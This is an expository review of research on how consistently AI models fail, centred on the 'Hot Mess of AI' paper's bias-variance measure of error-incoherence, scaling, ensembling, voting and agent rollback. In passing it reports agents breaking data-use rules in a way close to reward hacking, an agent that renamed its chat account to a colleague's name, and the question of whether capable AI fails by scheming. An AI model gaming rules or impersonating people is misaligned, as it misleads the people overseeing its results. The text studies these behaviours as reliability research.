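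The best evidence for lapses comes from *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, with three runs each. In 30.6 percent of the 876 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. When a failed run left out a required step, the same model had often carried out that step in another run of the same task. This was true of 44 to 89 percent of omitted steps, depending on the model, and of more than half for ten of the models. A model that skips a step it performs on another run probably doesn't have a fixed misunderstanding of the procedure.

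A single benchmark can contain both consistent and inconsistent failures. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs.

Rule-breaking can be inconsistent too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven with the highest scores. This is close to reward hacking, which ought to be a consistent failure, but it happened in only about 3 percent of the runs. The researchers make no claim about intent.

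### Why longer runs might drift apart

Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically first differ within the first 1 percent of the text. Two runs on a bug in the web framework Django began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. They expect such differences to grow as runs get longer, but did not test this.

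*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) covers 11 families of models and describes a slower process. On tasks that a model solved only some of the time, its failed runs drifted step by step away from the sequence of tool uses that successful runs shared, and no single early mistake accounted for the failure. On tasks that a model always failed, it consistently took a wrong path. Gradual drift is compatible with an early difference in wording, and in both cases a longer run gives runs more time to diverge.

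Very long runs can also end in sudden breakdowns. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. Of the results in these studies, these breakdowns are the most similar to the example of the AI that drifts off task while running a power plant. They showed no clear connection with how full the model's working memory was.

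### Results that point the other way

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) concludes that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, which seems to be the opposite finding. Both findings can be true, because Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that were all already reasoning. A model might give fewer different wrong answers when it reasons than when it doesn't, but its answers might still vary more on the questions where it reasons longest.

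The same paper summarizes other evidence that models often give consistent answers when they are wrong. In one experiment on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time on questions where more than 80 percent of its answers agreed. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) used a stricter test, counting an error as self-consistent only if all 15 random samples gave the same wrong answer as the model's most probable response. A standard detector that looks for disagreement between answers did slightly worse than chance at finding such errors.

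A model's consistency also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. In a small test on 20 questions, Mehta found that Claude took a single route per question at temperature 0 and an average of 1.7 routes at 0.7, with the same accuracy. This makes it hard to compare consistency across studies that use different settings. The comparison between long and short attempts is less affected because it uses the same model with the same settings.

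Inconsistency also can't keep rising with length indefinitely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) made tasks progressively longer and ran each version three times. On tasks that involve acting in a physical or simulated space, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 96 percent on the shortest version to 26, 11 and then 4 percent. For the GPT-5 models, the standard deviation between runs was 6 percentage points on the shortest version, rose to 17 and then 23, and fell back to 6 on the longest.

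On pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence can't exceed the success rate. Sonnet 4's error-incoherence was therefore at most 0.04 on the longest version, although Hägele and colleagues had found that it rose with length in that model. Sonnet 4 may have failed in a different way each time, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't record that. On such a score, inconsistency can grow with length only while the model still succeeds some of the time.

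Current models show the same effect. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) had agents work out the design of electronic circuits by experimenting with their pins, and ran each of 18 tasks twice. Without hints about what a circuit was for, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on a task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 16.0. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had much smaller gaps, but only because they scored close to zero both times.

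## Do larger models fail less consistently?

Sohl-Dickstein hypothesized in 2023 that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it behaves. Intelligence is hard to measure, so Hägele and colleagues mostly used model size in its place. A language model's size is its number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Companies often release families of models that share a design and differ mainly in size, and within a family the larger models usually do better on benchmarks. The researchers call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence, and a new small model can indeed beat an old large one.

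The evidence comes from ordinary language models, tiny models that imitate a mathematical procedure, and the survey in the 2023 essay. The tiny models and the survey support the hypothesis most clearly, but they are the least like the systems people use.

### Three families of language models

The main comparison used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions. Hägele and colleagues again used reasoning length to measure difficulty, sorting the questions by how much the 32-billion-parameter model wrote on average before answering. They then divided the questions into five equal groups and used the same groups for every Qwen3 model.

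Larger models made fewer errors in every group of questions and improved fastest on the hardest ones. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell with size, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though "The Hot Mess of AI" describes this trend as noisy. The results on GPQA were much the same.

The pattern arises because bias and variance shrink at different speeds. As a language model grows, its error tends to follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size divides the error by about the same factor. If N is the number of parameters and the two parts of the error follow separate power laws, then

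bias² = a × N^(−α) and variance = b × N^(−β)

error-incoherence = 1 ÷ (1 + (a/b) × N^(β − α))

The exponents α and β are the slopes of the bias and variance lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. If α is larger, bias falls faster than variance and error-incoherence rises towards 1; if β is larger, error-incoherence falls towards 0.

Suppose a tenfold increase in model size cuts the squared bias to a quarter but the variance only to a half. A model with a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1 has an error-incoherence of one third. A model ten times larger has 0.05 of each, so its error-incoherence is one half, and another tenfold increase raises it to two thirds. Over the same range, the total error falls from 0.3 to less than 0.04. The largest model is therefore the most reliable of the three, even though its errors are the least consistent.

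As the Qwen3 models got larger, bias (consistent error) fell at about the same rate in every group of questions. Variance (inconsistency between answers) fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias. Almost all of the difference between easy and hard questions therefore came from variance.

These slopes rest on few data points. The Qwen3 family covers the full range, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but that is less than a hundredfold increase, and each GPQA group has only about 90 questions. A power law also may not continue beyond the sizes tested. Yang and colleagues had found that the variance of image classifiers can rise with size before it declines.

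Hägele and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Error-incoherence on the hardest group again tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, covers the other groups too. As the Gemma 3 models grew, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups and rose slightly in the fifth.

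Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are not reasoning models, so the researchers had to prompt them to write out their working. When a model gave no answer that a program could read, the researchers recorded a probability of one quarter for each option. This gives an error of 1.4 under the KL measure, compared with 27.6 for a wrong letter, and 0.75 under the Brier score, compared with 2. An unreadable answer therefore counts for about 5 percent as much as a wrong one under KL and 38 percent as much under Brier. If small models produce more unreadable answers than large ones, this distorts the comparison between sizes, and by a different amount for each measure. Qwen3 doesn't have this problem.

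The way the researchers grouped the questions could also have produced part of the pattern. When they sorted the GPQA questions by each Qwen3 model's own reasoning length, all sizes showed almost the same rise in error-incoherence from short to long. For the size comparison, they sorted the questions by the 32-billion model's reasoning length. That length probably predicts the 32-billion model's inconsistency better than a small model's. Some questions are in the hardest group only because the large model happened to write a lot about them. A small model's results will therefore differ less from group to group, and the large model will look more consistent by comparison on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones, even if size has no effect on consistency.

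Reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 sizes, which limits this effect. But the trend on the hardest questions is also small. Sorting the questions by the smallest model's reasoning length would show how much of that trend remains.

### Fewer lapses, but a larger share

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the answers that the *Hot Mess* team had collected from the three families. They confirm that these models answered with single letters, which makes the KL measure easy to approximate. Over a whole set of questions, it is roughly

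error-incoherence ≈ attempts that depart from the model's most common answer ÷ attempts that miss the correct answer

A question that the model gets wrong every time adds to the bottom of this fraction and nothing to the top. As a model improves, such questions become rarer, and the ratio can climb even though the model changes its answers less often. For example, take two models that each answer 100 questions many times, and suppose that whenever they depart from a wrong answer they land on another wrong one:

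| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it usually gets right | 40 | 90 |
| Questions it usually gets wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Attempts that depart from its usual answer | 20% | 10% |
| Attempts that are wrong | 68% | 19% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.29 | 0.53 |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the small one, yet its error-incoherence is nearly twice as high. The mismatch remains under the Brier score, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.24 for the small model and 0.47 for the large one.

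Graham and colleagues therefore tried four other measures on the same data. Three don't use the answer key: how often two attempts at a question disagree, how often an attempt differs from the most common answer, and the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the options. The fourth is the lapse rate, or how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on GPQA, both on its hardest fifth and on the full set.

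This doesn't refute the original finding, since variance also falls as models grow in the *Hot Mess* results. The share of error due to variance is useful for judging whether a large model that has just failed would fail again on a second try, while the new measures compare how erratic large and small models are. On these multiple-choice questions, large models are less erratic.

Rising accuracy alone can produce the trend, as Graham and colleagues write, but it doesn't have to. Accuracy also rose on the easy questions, yet error-incoherence fell there, so departures from the usual answer must have fallen faster than errors did. One possible reason is that some easy questions have wrong answer keys, which keep the number of errors from falling below a certain level.

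Other research suggests that large models' errors are partly systematic. Hägele and colleagues cite a finding that larger models make more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. If two models pick the same wrong answer, random lapses are an unlikely cause. The models may have learned the same falsehood from similar training data, or the answer key may be wrong.

Larger models seem to be less consistent when they act as agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that smaller models were frequently as consistent from run to run as larger ones, or more so, even though calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size. The paper suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent because they consistently fail, as did the agents that scored close to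 zero on the circuit tasks.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used a different method and found that variance makes up a larger share of error in larger models. At each token in 58 biographies, Chakrabarti compared the log probabilities that smaller Qwen3 models gave to every possible next token with those from Qwen3-32B, which he treated as correct. The square of the average difference stands in for bias², and the spread of the differences across the possible tokens stands in for variance. Both shrank as the models grew, but the variance share rose from 31 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 49 percent at 14 billion.

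This is weaker support than it looks. Chakrabarti's variance is a spread over possible next words at one point in a text, and a model can have high variance without ever changing its final answer. The variance share also approaches 100 percent as any model gets close enough to the standard. When two sets of probabilities are close, the average gap is about half the variance. If the variance is 0.1, the average gap is about 0.05 and its square is 0.0025, so the variance share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0025), or about 98 percent. The 14-billion model is closer to Qwen3-32B than the 1.7-billion model is, so some of the increase was to be expected.

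The title of Chakrabarti's paper is also based on a ratio. On one of his tests, 63 percent of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of its responses, and this rate grew by 14 percent of its starting value, to about 72 percent, by the end. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate started at 11 percent and grew by 153 percent, to about 28 percent. The larger model got worse faster as it wrote, but its final rate was still much lower.

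### Teaching small models to go downhill

For their second line of evidence, Hägele and colleagues built models whose only task was to pursue a goal step by step. They wanted to know whether, as models get larger, they first learn what to aim for or how to pursue an aim reliably.

The goal was the lowest point of a curved surface:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how sharply the surface curves in each direction. The researchers chose a random A with a condition number of 50, so the surface curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. In two dimensions, it would look like a long, narrow valley. Such surfaces are hard for simple methods because the direction of steepest descent points mostly across the valley and only slightly along it.

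A hand-written program supplied the demonstrations. It started at a random point near the minimum, moved 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent, then worked out the new direction and moved again, for 4,096 steps. The researchers recorded 20,000 such paths, which contained about 80 million pairs of a position and the step the program took from it. They held back a tenth of the paths for testing.

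The researchers then turned the numbers into text, so that the task would resemble what a language model does. The vocabulary had twelve symbols, the ten digits and the plus and minus signs. For example, 0.5 becomes +150000, where + is the sign, 1 stands for the exponent in 5 × 10⁻¹, and 50000 gives the digits of 5.0000. A position and a step together take 56 symbols, and the dataset contained roughly 4.5 billion symbols. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these symbols one after another. The smallest had about 47,000 parameters and the largest 5 million, still thousands of times smaller than Qwen3-32B.

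During training, the models always started from a position that the program had reached. In the test, each model received a starting position and predicted a step. The researchers added that step to the position, fed the result back in, and repeated this 2,048 times, so any mistake carried over into later steps. They did this from 4,096 starting points and looked at where the paths ended.

Larger models predicted the next symbol more accurately, with the improvement following a smooth power law. On the full paths, they also followed the program's route for longer. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size. The smallest models stalled when they could no longer follow the route, which held their variance down. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective before they learn to carry out long action sequences reliably.

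The variance in this experiment is an unusual kind of inconsistency, though, because it comes entirely from the different starting points. The models chose their symbols without any randomness, so repeating an identical task, as the rest of the paper does, would have given an error-incoherence of exactly 0. The variance here measures how completely a model brings different starting points to the same destination.

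The program that the models imitated may also have skewed the result. Its steps all have the same length, so it can't settle at the lowest point and keeps stepping back and forth across it. A perfect imitation would do the same, and its end points would lie close to the target on all sides, so nearly all of its tiny error would be variance. A model that gets better at imitating this program should therefore move towards high error-incoherence anyway. In one example from the paper, the larger models did match the program's path almost perfectly by the end. Calculating the program's own bias and variance would show how much of their variance the models had copied from it.

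### The survey of 2023

The oldest evidence is a survey of opinions. Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up separate lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, with 60 entries in total.

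Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also drawn up the list of organisms. The intelligence raters were to judge an entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity uses it. The coherence raters got the same question in three wordings: how well the entity's behavior can be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed utility function (a formula that scores every outcome), how well the behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

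To avoid biasing the raters, Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis and shuffled the list for each of them. He had different people rank intelligence and coherence, so that no one could build a relationship between the two into their answers. He then averaged the rankings and plotted one against the other. The entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those that the other group considered less coherent. This was true of living creatures, institutions and machine learning models. At the same level of judged intelligence, machine learning models were judged far less coherent than living creatures.

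The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. This made Sohl-Dickstein suspicious of what the question had measured, and he called the survey a pilot. He also suggested that people may judge clever creatures incoherent because they can't follow what those creatures are doing. A crow may be just as consistent as a sea anemone, but its behavior is harder for an observer to understand.

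The three wordings probably made this worse. In the replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one commenter argued that the first two suggest something with one simple, well-defined aim, so a thermostat would rate as more coherent than Google. The third is about parts that work against each other. A person who sensibly pursues many complicated goals would score low on coherence under the first wording and high under the third.

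Hägele and colleagues included the survey in their paper, reversed the coherence rankings and labeled the result "error-incoherence". The raters judged how far an entity's behavior as a whole serves a consistent goal. Nobody asked them about errors or how errors divide into consistent and inconsistent parts, so the label is wrong. An animal could seldom make mistakes and still seem to have no overall purpose. The survey is evidence of what 11 scientists thought about coherence in early 2023, and the AI models they had in mind predate reasoning models.

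RobertM called the survey's inclusion "unserious". He added that if the survey shows anything, it is that coherence in the raters' sense is unrelated to how much harm an agent can do to others. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this in 2023, suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability doubles while the fraction drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the agent becomes 60 percent more effective even though it is less coherent.

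### What do the size results add up to?

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagreed about how to count the results. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM examined the curves and found that in most experiments, larger models' errors were more consistent or about as consistent as smaller models' errors. He accepted three clear exceptions, the downhill task and Gemma 3 on each of the two benchmarks, and dismissed the rising Qwen3 lines as noise. He had originally written "almost every" experiment, but softened this after David Johnston, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that several comparisons between commercial models had no clear direction. On one task, for instance, Claude Opus 4 was less consistent than Sonnet 4.

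Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how the experiments are weighed. He saw a robust rise in inconsistency in two of the three settings he counted, the survey and the downhill task, and mixed results in the third. He concluded that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors on a fixed task more consistent.

Counting settings equally gives a lot of weight to 11 raters and to models with at most 5 million parameters. The mixed setting is the only one with real language models, and most of its question groups go against the hypothesis. But RobertM's count has a weakness too, because it weights all five groups equally, although the hardest questions matter most to anyone who expects people to give capable models ever harder work. He judged by eye that the Qwen3 trend is noise, and neither side has yet tested the slopes statistically.

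They also disagreed about what the downhill task shows. RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability isn't the same as bias from a lack of propensity. He argued that a small model that stalls halfway down the slope does so because it can't do the calculation, not because it is trying to reach some other point, so its bias isn't evidence about misaligned goals. He thought the experiment provided almost no evidence about superintelligent AI. Sohl-Dickstein was puzzled by the distinction, since a lack of ability can itself give a model a tendency to behave in a certain way.

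Johnston thought that RobertM had dismissed the experiment too quickly. The key result was that bias fell faster than variance, which he took broadly as evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimizers, though he said he didn't know whether the task was a great test of this. RobertM answered that he expected both bias and variance to fall as models improve and had no confident view about which would fall faster.

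RobertM has the better argument about what bias means. Sohl-Dickstein is right that the measure counts every consistent error, whatever its cause, so a fall in bias can't show that a model has found the right goal. All the demonstrations led to the same lowest point, so the models had no other target to learn, and the larger ones may just be better at arithmetic.

A sharper test would give models a chance to learn the wrong target. Johnston mentioned a well-known case in which a video game agent that should have learned to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead. When the coin is moved, an agent like that still runs to the right competently but consistently fails to collect the coin. Researchers could build a downhill task with two possible targets that coincide in training and separate in the test, then see whether larger models settle on the right one, settle on the wrong one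 or switch between them.

Johnston called a well-calibrated version of the paper's message "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, but he was glad that someone had found a way to study the question. He also thought that Hägele and colleagues had correctly described the size results in their Twitter thread as an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and incoherence. They use the same phrase as a heading in their revised blog post, but in the caption of the chart beneath it they still describe larger and more intelligent systems as "often more incoherent in their errors".

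## Can inconsistent failures be reduced?

Making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues also used GPQA to test two remedies that leave the model unchanged. The first lets the model reason for longer, and the second combines several of its attempts into one answer.

### Larger reasoning budgets

Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, where only accuracy improved. The researchers used the low, medium and high reasoning settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and set limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4.

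This effect was much smaller than the difference between attempts that happened to run long or short at the same setting. Those long attempts were only about as accurate as the short ones, so the extra tokens from a larger budget seem more useful than those a model adds on its own.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps a model backtrack and correct its mistakes. They couldn't confirm this for the commercial models because the companies don't publish how their budgets work, so they studied Qwen3, whose reasoning anyone can read. They counted how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to the length of the reasoning, since reasoning models often write it when they stop to re-examine a step. If the word marked successful corrections, errors should be more consistent on questions where it appears often.

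The frequency of "Wait" had no consistent relationship with error-incoherence. On GPQA, the relationship was close to zero and varied between model sizes. On MMLU, error-incoherence rose with the frequency of "Wait" at every size, which the researchers thought might reflect overcautious self-review. A model can write "Wait" when it catches a slip or when it abandons a correct answer, and counting the word doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers also compared different questions, so models may simply have written "Wait" more often on harder ones.

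*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 attempts at the same question, using ten reasoning models, 300 mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond. Most models were less often correct when an attempt was longer or a larger share of the text was review. In mathematics, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate when it reviewed more. The best predictor of a wrong answer was the share of reasoning steps in abandoned lines of thought.

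When Feng and colleagues removed the abandoned attempts from reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, accuracy rose substantially. They concluded that a model which backtracks is still influenced by the mistake it has rejected. Hägele and colleagues take this to imply that models' natural error correction is "currently very ineffective", which goes further than the evidence, because the experiment shows only that backtracking is worse than never having made the mistake. Backtracking could still be better than carrying on with the mistake.

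### Combining attempts by one model

For the ensembling experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, with each answer giving a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities over groups of E answers, then measured how much the averages differed across ten such groups. Ten groups that share no answers can each contain up to 32 of the 320.

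Variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same:

error of the ensemble = bias² + variance ÷ E

The random deviations of separate attempts partly cancel when someone averages them, but the answer they deviate from stays where it is. Take the earlier example of a model that picks the correct option in 27 of 30 attempts and the same wrong one in the other three:

| Attempts averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
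|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.0225 | 0.0425 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.0056 | 0.0256 | 0.22 |

Averaging eight attempts removes almost four fifths of the error. But a model that picks the same wrong option every time has an error of 2, and it stays at 2 no matter how many attempts are averaged.

The formula holds for any independent attempts scored by squared error, so the experiment was more a check of the mathematics than a discovery about o4-mini. Under the KL measure, bias also fell slightly as the groups grew. The researchers attribute this to the tiny number they add to each probability, but the choice of average matters too. They combined attempts with an ordinary average, while KL bias uses a geometric one. If a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 on half its attempts and 0.5 on the other half, the rescaled geometric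 mean is 0.75 and the ordinary mean is 0.70. The KL bias therefore changes with group size even without the added number.

### Voting can make a wrong answer more certain

Most systems have to return a single answer, so instead of averaging probabilities, they generate several answers and keep the most common one. In an early experiment cited in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), this raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

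But a vote favors whatever answer the model gives most often. If a model is right in 90 percent of its attempts and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, a vote among nine attempts is wrong less than once in a thousand times. If the model is right in only 30 percent of its attempts, the same vote is right about 10 percent of the time. Voting makes both models more consistent, but it makes the second one less accurate.

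Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested voting on 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27 percent of the time. Voting raised this to 45 percent with about 64 attempts, and further attempts added little. Yet for 88 percent of the problems, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct. A system with a reliable way to check answers, such as a good set of software tests, could use those rare correct attempts, which voting discards.

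Only 20 percent of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of the model's attempts, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where correct answers were a minority and the wrong ones were scattered. The Brier score counts part of this scatter as bias. For example, a model that picks the correct option A in 40 percent of attempts and B, C and D in 20 percent each has a squared bias of 0.48. Averaging can't remove that bias, but a large enough vote would almost always pick A. High bias in the *Hot Mess* results therefore doesn't always mean that voting would fail.

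### Do different models make different mistakes?

If a model holds a false belief, combining more of its own attempts won't correct it. Another model may not share that belief, so combining answers from different models could remove some of the error that counts as bias for each one. How much it removes depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed even more often, though errors in the answer key may explain some of this.

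Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

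The table compares majority votes with the best member of each panel. The first three rows are Kohli's, and the last comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models.

| Questions | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, MNLI dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, SNLI dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
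| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

For 98.4 percent of the law questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Comparing a panel with its best model is slightly unfair to the panel, because identifying the best model requires the answer key. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5 percent accuracy on the MNLI questions, so the vote beat a model picked at random by 4.5 points. Giving better models more weight can also help. *Best-of-∞* (2025) describes a method for choosing the weights so that a panel draws on its members' different strengths. In Kohli's tests, however, established methods of weighting votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would have achieved.

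### Agents that can't start again

Hägele and colleagues doubt that ensembling will help much with agents, because agents usually can't reset the world between attempts. If eight copies of an agent each pay a different supplier, those payments can't be averaged into one. They also argue that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it.

A simple model shows how much correction could matter. Suppose every action pushes an agent off course by a random amount with variance v. After 100 independent actions, the variance is 100v. If the agent also removes a tenth of its accumulated deviation at every step, the variance levels off at about 5.3v, no matter how long the run is. But the agent has to know the right course. If its estimate of that course is consistently wrong, the same correction will reliably bring it to the wrong place, making its error consistent.

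One way around irreversibility is to vote before acting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, they sampled answers from the small model GPT-4.1 mini until one answer led every other by three votes, and only then made the move. If the model is right with probability p and there is just one competing wrong answer, then

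chance of choosing the wrong move = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))³)

A model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With the voting rule, the chance of any mistake is about one in a thousand, and the actual run had none.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but at first they weren't independent enough, and some moves produced wrong answers far more often than others. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding every answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten answers beyond roughly 700 tokens was wrong, so unusual length was a warning sign here, as it was for inconsistency on GPQA. Even with this filtering, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

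This is the strongest evidence that inconsistency over a long run is fixable, but the task was well suited to voting. The prompt contained the full strategy, every move had one right answer, and a program could tell when two answers matched. An agent repairing software may have five sensible next commands, which would split the vote. Voting on each command also doesn't correct a bad plan.

The alternative is to let the agent act and undo its mistakes afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which may not be recoverable. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others can't be exactly reversed but can be acceptably remedied, and some can be neither reversed nor remedied. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the agent's computing environment together, and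 keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. Feng and colleagues' result suggests that such a record might instead make the agent more likely to repeat its mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore discards claims that were true only on the abandoned path and keeps the more general lessons. Few systems have anything similar. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

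An agent also has to notice that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

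The researchers had Claude trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. These figures overstate how badly agents correct themselves, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered.

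Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, they expected the restored agent to repeat the faulty plan or policy. But they had only one run of each task, and an agent that chose a bad plan by chance might choose a better one the second time. Only repeated runs would show how many of the 56 failures were due to chance.

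## Does inconsistency between attempts mean that a model has no stable goals?

"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably do so "in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". Its experiments measured inconsistency, but not whether the models had stable goals.

A beginner at darts aims for the bullseye with every throw and misses in a different direction each time. The error is mostly variance, although the goal never changes. Another player also aims for the bullseye, but a faulty throwing action sends every dart to the left, so that player's error is mostly bias.

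In the paper's downhill experiment, inconsistent errors also went together with better pursuit of a fixed target. The larger models got closer to the lowest point than the smaller ones did, but their error-incoherence was higher. This was the one setting where the researchers knew what the models had learned to aim for.

The sentence about stable goals could also mean only that the failures serve no goal, even if the model has one. This fits the power plant example, where the AI intends to run the plant. On that reading, high variance is evidence against a wrong goal causing the failures, but it doesn't show whether the model has a right one. However, Hägele and colleagues begin their blog post by asking whether AI systems will fail by "taking nonsensical actions that do not further any goal", which encourages the broader reading.

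### Five things called coherence

Much of the argument about the paper came from people using one word for different properties. At least five are involved:

| Meaning of coherence | Example of its absence | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Making the same errors on every attempt | A model answers A, then C, then B | Many attempts at the same task |
| Making few errors | A model is usually wrong | A success rate |
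| Keeping to a plan within one attempt | An agent sets out to fix a bug and ends up renaming unrelated files | A record of the whole attempt |
| Having preferences that fit a utility function | A model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea | Choices between many pairs of outcomes |
| Not undermining oneself | One part of an agent deletes files that another part needs | A comparison with what the parts could achieve together |

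Error-incoherence covers only the first row, and a system can do well on one row and badly on another. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* described a person who keeps making the same kind of commitment and then abandoning it, without learning from the record. This person undermines themselves very predictably, so if each commitment counted as an attempt, the error would be all bias. Gemini's five failed runs on the plotting library bug were also consistent with one another but made no progress, as it repeated the same commands until it ran out of steps.

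Another commenter found it ridiculous for the paper to suggest that agents get less coherent as they become more capable, since AI companies are competing to do well on the benchmark of METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The commenter argued that a system which solves new problems through long chains of reasoning has to stay coherent along the whole chain. That argument holds for the second and third rows of the table. It doesn't conflict with the paper's measurements, because an agent can succeed at longer tasks than its predecessor and still vary more in how it fails.

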